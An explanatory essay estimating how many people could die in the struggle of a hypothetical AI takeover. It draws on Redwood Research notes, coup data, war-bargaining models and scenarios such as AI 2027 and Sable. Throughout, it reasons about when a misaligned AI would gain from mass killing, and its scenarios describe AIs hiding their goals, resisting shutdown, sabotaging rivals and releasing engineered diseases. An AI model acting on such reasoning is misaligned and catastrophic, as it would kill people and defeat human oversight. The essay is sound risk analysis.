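# How many people could die in the struggle of an AI takeover

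## Which deaths belong to the takeover itself?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power from humans, who lose control of their future. Much of the debate about it concerns human extinction, which would probably come after the AI systems had won. People could also die earlier, while the outcome was still undecided, including people who took no part in the fighting. The death toll of that struggle depends first on which deaths one counts.

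*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the usual argument for taking the risk of a takeover seriously. AI systems may come to outperform people in many fields and outnumber them, and companies and armies may give these systems important work. Some of the systems will probably pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions because those actions promote some end. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any end, so such systems would tend to seek them. Ensuring that a system's goals include respect for human life is an unsolved technical problem. Bales, a philosopher, considers this argument far from decisive and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Leading researchers also disagree about it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously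 ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton take the threat seriously.

### Takeover and disempowerment

Ryan Greenblatt defined takeover more exactly in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Greenblatt's definition, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all the power of the civilisations that began on Earth. The definition excludes power that the AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, if they largely keep their side of the deals. A system is misaligned if it goes egregiously against its developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls it.

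Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A general who stages a coup with obedient AI systems has not caused an AI takeover, because a human holds the power at the end. A government that trades control of its economy to an AI, and gets what the AI promised in return, has made a bargain, which doesn't count as a takeover either. Greenblatt also excludes futures in which emulated human minds, running on computers, hold an appreciable share of power.

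Disempowerment is a wider idea, and Bales separates three senses of it. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to get food and shelter and to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops. In the sections that follow, "disempowerment" means disenfranchisement, whether or not humans survive. Billions of people could be disempowered and still live comfortably, while an attempted takeover could kill millions and fail, leaving humans in charge.

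### Three routes to death

Greenblatt guesses that if an AI takeover happened, around half of the people now alive would die on average, and describes three main ways it could kill them. One is the struggle for power. Killing large numbers of people might raise an AI's chance of winning power or help it keep power, and failed attempts along the way might kill many more.

Industrial expansion could kill people after the struggle was over. AI systems with full control of the planet might build so many factories and power stations that the waste heat boiled the oceans, or they might consume the biosphere for energy and materials. People would die because the AIs made no effort to keep them alive. The Redwood Research notes also allow for an AI that wants to kill humans, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, perhaps because its training left it with strong preferences about people.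 Greenblatt considers this unlikely but does not dismiss it.

The deaths that belong to the takeover itself, called "collateral deaths" here, are those caused by the contest for control, as a means or a side effect, where exterminating humanity is not the aim. Whether a death belongs in this group depends on its cause more than its date. Greenblatt counts killings after an incomplete takeover as part of the takeover if their purpose is to remove a remaining human threat. Suppose an AI holds most of the world but a surviving navy still threatens it, and it destroys the navy's home ports five years after its first victory. The deaths in the ports would be collateral deaths. If the same AI later floods a coast to cool its data centres, the drownings would not be, because they result from industrial expansion.

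Estimates also differ in what they count as a death. Greenblatt's total includes people whom an AI changes into someone very different without their consent, and people whose brains it scans and copies into a computer against their will. Estimates that start from records of wars, famines and epidemics count only ordinary deaths, because those records contain no such cases.

### Four kinds of collateral death

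The struggle over an AI takeover could kill people in four ways. Greenblatt names two of them, killing as a means and failed attempts. Deaths from the side effects of attacks and from human countermeasures should also count, because the same struggle would cause them. The examples below are invented.

An AI kills as a means when its takeover plan would fail if everyone survived. For example, an AI that has copied itself into data centres in several countries might expect their governments to bomb the buildings. It might then release a lethal disease so that too few people remain alive to plan the raids, fly the aircraft and repair them.

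Deaths are side effects of an attack when the attacker does not need them. For example, an AI might shut down a country's electricity grid in January to disable its radar and military communications. The radar would stop working within seconds. Over the next three weeks, people would die in unheated flats and in hospitals whose generators had run out of fuel, and none of those deaths would bring the AI closer to control.

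Failed takeover attempts can kill in both of these ways and leave humans in power. For example, an AI that runs logistics for an army might forge orders to start a war it could gain from. Two countries might then exchange missiles for four days before engineers find the forgery and delete the system. Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, meaning systems that act outside human control, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death. Greenblatt also notes that some safety measures could reduce these deaths even if they did not prevent a takeover in the long run. An estimate of the deaths "given a takeover" includes deaths from failed attempts that come before a successful one, but omits deaths from failed attempts in worlds where no AI ever succeeds.

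Human countermeasures can kill people whom the AI did not attack. If a government learned that a hostile system was spreading through commercial networks, it could order every data centre and mobile network in the country to close. The order may be wise, but it would also stop the software that pharmacies use to order insulin and that dispatchers use to send ambulances. A more extreme countermeasure would be a missile strike on data centres in a neighbouring country, which might retaliate with its own missiles.

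One event can involve several of these kinds of death, and people killed by a blackout die in the same ways whether an AI or a ministry cut the power. The distinction matters for prediction because an AI with some reluctance to kill might decide not to use a lethal disease, but its reluctance would do much less to restrain a frightened government.

### Collateral deaths and the law of war

In the law of war, "collateral" has a narrower meaning. Fischer, in *Collateral Damage*, defines it as harm to civilians and their property from attacks on military targets, and adds that the word does not properly apply to attacks aimed at the civilian population. Sari, in the 2025 law journal article *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, similarly defines incidental civilian harm as an undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective.

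Harm to civilians can be legally incidental even when the attacker is certain it will happen. Sari's main example is an enemy unit in the basement of a tower block. If an air force bombs the unit, the deaths of the residents upstairs are incidental even if the commander was sure they would die, and even if the residents outnumber the soldiers. Another lawyer, Luigi Daniele, argues that harm stops being incidental once it is the larger effect of an attack. Sari replies that neither the treaties nor state practice supports this. An incidental death can still be unlawful, since the law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The difference between incidental harm and a direct attack on civilians is the intended target. In Germain Katanga's case, the International Criminal Court examined a 2003 assault on the Congolese village of Bogoro,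 which contained both fighters and civilians. It found that the attackers had deliberately targeted civilians, killing some with machetes, and the presence of a military target nearby did not make those deaths incidental.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes how philosophers draw the same distinction with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number with the same certainty, but only the terror bomber needs the deaths to achieve his aim. An AI that released a lethal disease to remove opposition would be like the terror bomber, and a lawyer would not classify its victims as collateral deaths.

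Some deaths are hard to classify. Suppose an AI spreads an illness meant to put soldiers and officials in bed for a month, and 2% of the patients die. The plan would work equally well if they all recovered, which suggests that the deaths are a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty the problem of closeness, in which some harms are so closely tied to the chosen means that it is hard to say the attacker did not intend them. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the attacker deliberately involves the victims to gain something from their involvement. Quinn's test makes the patients victims of direct agency, the more serious category, even though nobody wanted them to die.

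We can count the dead without settling such disputes. The looser meaning of "collateral" includes the victims of both the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, as well as soldiers, whom the law treats as legitimate targets and not as collateral damage. It excludes only killing meant to exterminate humanity and deaths from industrial expansion. Used this way, the term implies nothing about blame and covers the deaths that a struggle for control could cause even if the winner did not want to eliminate humanity.

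### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

Deaths can also be direct or indirect. Direct deaths result from the violence itself, such as a bomb or a bullet, and indirect deaths from the hunger, disease and lost medical care that follow. Fischer mentions the 1991 Gulf War, when allied aircraft destroyed almost all of Iraq's power plants and many civilians died because hospitals had no electricity. Iraq described those deaths as disproportionate collateral damage. They were indirect because the patients died later and away from the bombed plants.

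Whether a death is direct or indirect is a separate question from whether it is a means or a side effect. A besieging army that starves a city into surrender causes indirect deaths on purpose. A shell that hits a barracks and kills a passing cyclist causes a direct death that the gunners did not intend. Deaths from disease can be direct or indirect. If an AI releases an engineered disease as a weapon, the deaths are direct because the disease is itself the violence, whereas a cholera outbreak in a city without clean water kills indirectly.

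Indirect deaths are hard to count one at a time. If someone dies of a heart attack because no ambulance came, the death certificate may record only the heart attack. Statisticians therefore estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected in the same period without the event. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023, while governments reported 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths. For each reported death there were roughly two more, partly because countries missed deaths from the virus and partly because the pandemic disrupted health care and much else. Indirect deaths made up a large part of the gap in 2020, but by 2023 there were about nine further deaths for each reported one, largely because testing had declined.

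A takeover would make excess deaths harder to estimate. The method needs a reliable count of all deaths and a sound guess at how many people would have died anyway. Even in 2023, WHO received cause-of-death information for only about a third of the world's estimated 61 million deaths. After a conflict that destroyed registries and networks, survivors might know the toll only to within tens of millions. The count also would not separate the victims of an AI's attack from those of a government's response to it.

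### The scale in absolute numbers

Forecasters usually give the toll of a takeover as a share of humanity, which hides how large the numbers are. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026) puts the world population at 8.3 billion, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July, so 1% of humanity is about 82 or 83 million people. Estimates of deaths in the Second World War range from roughly 50 million to 80 million, depending largely on how many deaths from famine and disease a historian includes. About 2.3 billion people were alive when the war began.

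| Event or share | Deaths | Share of people alive at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 pandemic, excess deaths 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | about 0.3% |
| All deaths from every cause in 2023 | 61 million | about 0.8% |
| Second World War | roughly 50 to 80 million | about 2% to 3.5% |
| 1% of the present population | 83 million | 1% |
| 10% of the present population | 830 million | 10% |
| 50% of the present population | 4.15 billion | 50% |

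A takeover that killed 1% of humanity would cause nearly four times as many deaths as the COVID-19 pandemic and slightly more than the higher estimates for the Second World War. The war killed a larger share of the people alive at the time, equivalent to about 180 to 290 million people today. Comparisons with known events begin to fail at 10%, which would equal more than 13 years of deaths from all causes at the 2023 rate, and a toll of 50% would equal 68 years.

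No AI takeover has happened, so every published estimate of the death toll combines evidence from other disasters with a judgment about what AI systems would be able and willing to do. Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative, and one reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions replied with very different probabilities. Past blackouts, for example, provide evidence of how many people die when the power fails for a day or a week. But we can only judge whether an AI would cut the power to one city or to a continent, and whether engineers could restore it while the AI was still fighting them. The estimated toll can vary a thousandfold depending on those judgments.

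## Would an AI that does not want people dead kill them to win?

An AI that does not want to harm anyone could still kill people if their deaths made it more likely to win. People who debate whether it would do so reason about incentives and compare AI with humans who have seized power.

Much of the debate goes back to an exchange between two AI safety researchers, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them for two reasons. The first is that its expanding industry would use up the sunlight and living matter on which people depend. The second concerns the struggle for control. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might threaten the first. Soares thought it would be easier to kill everyone than to monitor them well enough to catch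 every such project while they tried to evade surveillance.

One commenter answered that an advanced AI society could keep every human under surveillance by several superintelligent guards, using less than a trillionth of its resources. Christiano similarly estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. If these estimates are right, a dominant AI would have almost no reason to kill people out of fear. The same argument does not apply to an AI that is still fighting for control, and Christiano's reasons for expecting mass death mostly concern conflict.

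### Reasons to kill

Christiano thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if the AI is weak. A weak AI in this sense has a real chance of taking over but also of losing, and it may still be more capable than any person.

Such an AI might threaten people to force humans to back down, and then carry out its threats. For example, an AI that controlled the water supply of several cities might threaten to poison one city's water unless an army called off a raid on its data centres. If the army attacked anyway, the AI would have to choose between killing the inhabitants and showing governments that its threats were empty. It would have preferred the army to yield and nobody to die. The number of deaths from such threats would therefore depend on how humans responded as well as on the AI's reluctance to kill.

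A weak AI might also kill people because it had no gentler way to make them harmless. A very powerful AI could perhaps disable missiles in their silos and watch every laboratory, but a weaker one might have only crude means, such as a virus. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research wrote that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missile launches, sabotage and a competing AI, and that a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan simpler and easier to predict. The AI could still have this reason to kill after a first victory, for as long as some humans threatened its control.

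War between AIs could kill people who posed no threat to either side. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Developing a couple of days faster would bring AI society as a whole almost no extra resources in the long run, but it could decide which of two evenly matched AIs at war ends up with most of the resources. Each side might then seize farmland, fuel and power stations that humans need to live, and neither could stop without falling behind if the other continued. Soares disagreed mainly about whether evenly matched AIs would fight a long war. He expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that no opponent could stop it.

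Rivalry between AIs could also make an AI strike humans earlier. Another commenter under the Redwood Research notes pointed out that a risky plan becomes more attractive to an AI that fears a rival with different goals may launch its own coup at any moment.

The risk also grows with the number of rogue AIs, because one in an unusual position might gain from mass death even if a typical one would not. Suppose each rogue AI has a 5% chance of being in a position where mass killing is possible and would help it. If their positions are independent, the chance that at least one is in that position is about 40% with ten AIs and about 92% with fifty. The risk would grow more slowly if their positions are correlated, which they may be, since copies of one system would share goals and often circumstances.

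The commenter who brought up the virus objected that the number of misaligned AIs hardly matters, because near-extinction would benefit almost any of them that was not powerful enough to ignore humanity. If so, the danger is already high with a single AI. Greenblatt replied that this is unclear, and that his argument about the number of AIs is meant for the case in which a given rogue AI would not benefit. Having more AIs adds most to the danger when mass killing would rarely benefit an AI.

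### Reasons to hold back

War harms both sides, which is why most conflicts of interest end without it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model from political science to AI and humanity. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources. A has a chance *p* of winning a war, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the pot. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together they expect 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal leaves an extra *d* to divide. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot leaves both better off.

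Goldstein, a philosopher, nevertheless thinks that war between AI and humanity is fairly likely, because the conditions for a deal may be missing. The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the pot can give both that much. They are likely to disagree because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Some officials might also assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%.

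Changes in power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on their odds of winning. Humans would expect a rapidly improving AI to be stronger next year and to demand better terms, which gives them a reason to attack now. The AI can foresee this and strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also concludes that rational humans who expect an AI to turn against them would try to shut it down before it gained too much power. Goldstein notes that a compromise over an off-switch is especially hard to reach because accepting one would weaken the AI in every later negotiation.

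A war with an AI might also be harder to limit than a war between humans. Goldstein argues that armies restrain themselves partly because they recognise similarities in each other. Each has cities and civilians and can expect the other to spare them in return, but an AI may have neither. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An AI and a government that both wanted a limited war could still bomb and poison each other's support systems because neither trusted the other to stop.

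Goldstein's argument covers AIs whose power is comparable to humanity's. A far stronger AI would lose little by fighting, much as a person loses little by stepping on an anthill. Expected losses from war therefore restrain an AI less as it grows stronger, and by the time it is dominant, any restraint must have another source.

Violence can also provoke a stronger response, which gives an AI a reason to build up power quietly. In Greenblatt's reading of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, killing large numbers of people at the end hardly changed the AI's prospects. Mass killing at any earlier stage would have made the outcome less predictable and given humans a reason to fight back, when the AI could have kept gaining power without it. Sparing people may also keep human allies on the AI's side during the transition. An AI that could not act physically on its own would need guards, lawyers and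 technicians, and they would be less willing to help if their families were dying.

An AI might also need humans to keep its computers running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. Graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each stage has only a few important producers in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is something only engineers who learned it on the job have.

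One objection is that a very capable AI could learn to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be sure it would succeed without trying, and that an AI building its own chip factories would be far easier to notice than one that was only lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the engineers to work for it, but it would need the cooperation of many people across many countries. One critic complained that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because its author did not try to solve them the way a strongly motivated AI would.

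The supply-chain argument seems sound as a reason not to kill everyone at once, but it gives less protection against smaller massacres. An AI could try to spare the regions that make chips and electricity while killing people elsewhere. That would still be risky, because a factory it spared might depend on a supplier it had not identified in a country it attacked. The protection is also temporary. If companies build robotic mines, power stations and chip factories for profit, an AI can watch the whole system work and need not run suspicious tests of its own.

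*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) draws on economic theories of bandits and dictators to give another reason why a living population may be worth more to an AI than a dead one. The AI in Thompson's model doesn't care about human welfare and wants only what humans produce. While humans can still punish theft, for instance by cutting the AI's electricity, the AI can gain more by trading than by stealing. The threat works only if humans would be better off punishing the AI than tolerating the theft.

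If humans cannot punish the AI, they may still be able to move to the territory of a rival AI, which gives each AI a reason not to take too much. A patient AI that rules everywhere will still leave people enough to stay productive, because it expects to take a share of their output for years. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI cares only about the short term.

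Thompson's argument depends on humans producing something that the AI cannot get with fewer resources without them. Soares had already answered a version of it by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. In Thompson's harsher cases, humans are also too weak to threaten the AI, so it never has to weigh the value of their work against the danger of leaving them alive. During a struggle for control it would have to, because an engineer who keeps the power on may later help to blow up a data centre.

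### Deaths in coups

A coup is perhaps the closest human counterpart to a takeover by AI systems that already work inside governments and armies. Coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, and Greenblatt found this a moderately persuasive reason to expect fewer deaths from an AI takeover. Avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for a coup's leader, and Greenblatt thinks this applies to AI too.

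Several readers disagreed, arguing that coup leaders want to rule a population and would lose much of what they hoped to gain by killing it, whereas an AI may have no use for subjects. Greenblatt answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few citizens, but conceded that indiscriminate killing does little to help human plotters and might help an AI more. Another reader replied that even a ruler who lives off mines has to sell the minerals abroad, and that mass murder tends to bring sanctions. Sanctions would not deter an AI that planned to take over the whole world, because it would have no foreign customers.

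The political scientist De Bruin (2019) provides some evidence on the first part of this dispute in *Will there be blood?*, using data she collected on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Just under half of the attempts killed anyone, so the median attempt killed nobody. The coup leaders were often ambitious and armed, and many had little concern for human life, but their attempts usually succeeded or failed without a massacre.

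De Bruin's explanation of why some coups turn violent is more useful for thinking about AI than the overall rate. Coups against military regimes were less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin thinks this is because military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and are more sensitive to the downsides of using force against it. They also tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to cling to it. These findings fit Goldstein's account of why wars happen. They also suggest that people would resist an AI much more fiercely if they expected it to kill them afterwards, even if it had no such plan.

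Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. A general can often order the troops in the capital to stay in their barracks, while a sergeant may have to fight them. An AI that already directed a country's communications and logistics would be more like the general, and one that had escaped from a company's servers and controlled a few thousand stolen computers would be more like the sergeant. This is only an analogy, but it supports the idea that a weaker AI would kill more people.

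Coup statistics also leave out many of the bloodiest ways of taking power. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, define a coup as a forceful seizure of power by a faction within a country's own elite. Their list excludes social revolutions, rebel victories in civil wars, and invasions, so it omits the Khmer Rouge's victory in Cambodia in 1975, the rebel capture of Rwanda's capital in 1994, and the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003. Their death count covers people killed during the coup or as a direct result of it, including executions, so it would not include deaths in a civil war that broke out the following year.

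The definition matters because an AI takeover might not begin inside the elite. If governments had given an AI control of their armed forces, the record of coups would be a reasonable guide to how violently it might seize one country. If the AI had to defeat those forces from outside, rebellions and invasions would be better comparisons. Coups also have a much smaller aim than a global takeover. A colonel who seizes power in one country does not have to subdue its neighbours, which usually accept the new government. An AI seeking effectively all power would eventually have to deal with every government that could still resist it, including several with nuclear weapons.

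### When killing would pay

A small model shows how these reasons fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an AI is choosing between two plans for taking over, and one of them kills a further share *f* of humanity but raises the AI's chance of winning by *g*. Give victory a value of 1, and let *w* be the value the AI places on the survival of all humans, measured on the same scale. An AI with *w* = 0.2 would accept a fall of 20 percentage points in its chance of winning to save everyone. The AI chooses the deadlier plan if

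*g* > *w* × *f*.

The same rule applies whether the deaths are a means to victory or a side effect of an attack. Suppose the deadlier plan kills 30% of humanity, or about 2.5 billion people, and raises the AI's chance of winning by five percentage points. The AI spares these people only if its *w* is above 0.05 divided by 0.3, or about 0.17. An AI with *w* = 0.1 cares about humans a good deal, since it would give up a tenth of its chance at controlling the world to save them all, but it would still choose the deadlier plan. If that plan raises its chance of winning by only one in a billion, a *w* of about three in a billion is enough to save them.

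| Position of the AI | Gain in its chance of winning from killing 30% of humanity | Weight on human survival needed to spare them |
|---|---|---|
| Close to defeat, with one way out | 0.4 | above 1.3 |
| Struggling | 0.05 | above 0.17 |
| Well ahead | 0.001 | above 0.003 |
| Dominant | one in a billion | above 3 in a billion |
| Dependent on human workers, or certain to provoke a fatal response | below zero | none |

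An AI's strength matters so much because killing people cannot raise its chance of winning by more than its current chance of losing. An AI with a 60% chance of victory could gain up to 40 percentage points from mass killing, while an AI whose chance of losing is one in a billion could gain at most one in a billion. This is why the same slight concern for humans can stop a dominant AI from killing people but fail to stop a struggling one, which has far more to gain from it.

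In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. He thinks an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive could prevent many deaths from industrial expansion, but would probably do little to reduce deaths from the takeover itself. A large motivation could reduce those too, especially if keeping humans alive was one of the AI's main aims. Elsewhere in the notes, "large" means more than one part in a thousand. In the model, an AI with a weight of one in a thousand would kill 30% of humanity to raise its chance of winning by anything more than three in ten thousand. A motivation that is large by Greenblatt's standard would therefore not prevent the killing in most contests whose outcome was seriously in doubt.

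The bottom row of the table shows that even an AI with no concern for people (*w* = 0) spares them if killing them would cut off its electricity or unite every army against it. The most dangerous AI is therefore probably one of intermediate power, which can manage without most people but cannot yet be sure of defeating them. A weaker AI that depends completely on humans has little to gain from killing them, and a dominant AI can let them live at little risk to itself.

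Some critics doubt that slight concern would lead even a dominant AI to spare humanity. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes described someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. This person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that compared humanity's survival with an extra galaxy might likewise choose the galaxy every time, even if a galaxy was only a billionth of everything it could reach. In the model, such an AI has a *w* far below three in a billion. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to spend about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on keeping humans alive. The critics still doubt that AIs would have that kind of concern.

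### What the model leaves out

The model treats the takeover as a single decision, but a real AI could wait. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning today and would have a 90% chance after building up its strength for two years. If there is a 5% chance each year that humans or a rival AI will stop it first, waiting gives it about an 81% chance of winning, so it should wait. If the yearly risk is 30%, waiting gives it only about a 44% chance, so it should attack now. It would then fight from a weaker position, where killing people helps it more. Rivals and frightened governments could therefore raise the death toll by making the AI hurry, though a government that waited might lose its only chance to stop the AI.

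Impatient AIs might attempt fewer takeovers than patient ones but kill more people in each attempt. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* finds that an AI which expects to exist indefinitely, and gives great weight to the distant future, may want so much to secure that future that it would take over at the slightest opportunity. Greenblatt agrees that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would care less about gains that arrived late, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans in the meantime. But it would also have no reason to build up power quietly or, in Thompson's model, to keep a captive population productive.

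The AI may also misjudge what it would gain. Suppose it believes that a pandemic would raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, when in fact the human response would lower it by ten. An AI with little concern for people would release the disease, kill billions and make its own defeat more likely. Goldstein's reasons for expecting humans to misjudge a war with AI partly apply to the AI too, because it would also have no earlier war to learn from and its behaviour in new situations can be unpredictable. Having many AIs makes the problem worse. If twenty AIs each estimate the gain from an attack and some err, the one that attacks is likely to be one that overestimated it. Greater intelligence should reduce such errors, but even a very intelligent AI could lack information such as a submarine's orders.

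An AI's concern for people could also be real but ineffective. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations hardly ever pursue small priorities well when these differ from the rest of their work, even if they would take little effort. A company may sincerely prefer not to poison a stream but have nobody check the drain. Similarly, an AI with a faint preference for human survival might never act to protect anyone. This would matter most for a dominant AI, because people under its control might have no other protection than that preference.

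An AI might also follow a rule against killing, however much it would gain by breaking it, and then the formula would not apply. But the rule might have gaps. An AI that refused to kill anyone as a means to an end could still cut off a country's power if it regarded the resulting deaths as a side effect.

The gain from killing also changes as more people die. Greenblatt asked in the comments whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds more than killing 30%. The answer affects the toll as much as the AI's values do. Suppose the first tenth of humanity to die includes most of the soldiers, officials and engineers who could stop the AI, so killing them raises its chance of winning by four percentage points. Killing the next fifth adds one point, and killing a further three-fifths adds half a point. An AI with *w* = 0.1 would stop after the first tenth. With *w* = 0.03 it would stop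 at 30%, and with *w* = 0.005 it would go on to 90%. The last survivors might be the hardest to reach, since wiping out the species would not be easy, as a RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

Killing might also help the AI only if it killed nearly everyone. Killing 30% of humanity might leave the surviving governments angry, alert and still armed, lowering the AI's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Killing 90% might destroy those governments and raise its chance by five. One reader of the Redwood Research notes argued along these lines that an AI should usually prefer to kill almost everyone, because that removes humanity as an intelligent opponent. Given these odds, an AI would not choose to kill 30%. It would either leave people alone or try to kill nearly all of them, and a modest difference in how much it cared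 about humans could determine which.

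## What do detailed takeover scenarios say about who dies?

We cannot tell from incentives when people would die in a takeover, and the timing helps to show whether they die in the struggle or from what the AI does afterwards. Several researchers have written step-by-step fictional takeovers. In the best known of these, nearly everyone dies, but the mass killing starts only after the AI has effectively won.

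### Killing after the contest is over

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI that some of the company's researchers rightly suspect of working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals, and by the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress and military leaders. It could perhaps launch an open coup at that point, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps gaining influence through useful advice and ordinary lobbying. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the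 last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future.

The mass killing comes two and a half years later. In the meantime, the United States and China build up huge arsenals of drones and missiles, each on the advice of its own AI. The two AIs have different goals but would rather not fight each other. They arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people welcome without knowing that it serves the AIs. Robots soon do nearly all the work, while humans live on a generous basic income. By 2030 the robot economy has run out of room to expand, and people are in Consensus-1's way. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, most of them within hours, and sends drones after survivors in places like bunkers and submarines.

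The AI kills these people to clear space for its industry, so they are not collateral deaths in the sense used here. The struggle also seems to be over by 2030, since the AI has already captured governments and the media, and everyone knows that it could overpower them. Greenblatt's comment on the Redwood Research notes, that the killing made almost no difference to the AI's prospects, fits this reading. There is some room for doubt, because the chapter is titled "Takeover" and explains the AI's long wait by its wish to be sure of success, as if the contest were still open. Still, almost none of the story's more than 8 billion deaths belong to the struggle.

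Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the killing would go so smoothly. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that people would also have powers far beyond today's, and that an engineered disease is much less certain to succeed when both sides have advanced AI. Buterin wants individuals to have AI on their own machines that is loyal to them. In the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might sabotage them. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether humans could tell by then which AIs were aligned.

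If Buterin is right, fewer people would die in the first attack, but the survivors might be able to fight back. If they did, the deaths that followed would be part of a struggle for control. Better defences could save billions of lives in 2030 but also lead to the war that the AIs in the story avoided.

In another scenario, people lose power and then die, though no one planned to kill them. It comes from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman collected several ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. A few protest violently, and the machines kill them. These protesters, who have no chance of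 winning, are the only people who die in anything like a struggle for control.

### Killing to win

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tell a story in which an AI kills hundreds of millions of people before its victory is secure. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from Galvanic, the company that built it, and quietly gathers money and computers. After some months it worries most about competing AIs, so it sabotages rival companies. But it cannot reach a few military laboratories that keep their machines off outside networks.

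Sable still needs people to run the world's infrastructure, so killing everyone would be a mistake. It designs a disease that lets it choose whom to save. The infection feels like a mild cold but causes cancer about a month later. Within six months of the outbreak, 10% of humanity is dead, or about 830 million people at today's population.

The epidemic helps Sable in several ways. It kills a disproportionate number of AI researchers, many of whom attended a conference in San Francisco during the early spread. It also leaves so many jobs empty that people stop resisting automation. Each patient needs an individual cure, so the world uses every graphics processor to run a smaller version of Sable that can design one. Sable would have gained the processors even if every patient had recovered, so it is hard to say how many of the 830 million deaths were a means to its ends and how many were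 a side effect.

The cancers return a year later, and robots replace workers as they die. SuperSummary gives no figure for these later deaths. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself and quickly becomes a superintelligence. By then it no longer needs anyone else to die in order to win, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. Its industry could also kill them by boiling the oceans, destroying crops or blocking out the sun.

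A short account can easily merge these two phases. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes an AI that kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer. In the book, the disease helps the AI gain control, and the AI later becomes a superintelligence and kills the survivors. Only the deaths before it kills the survivors help us estimate how many people could die in the struggle.

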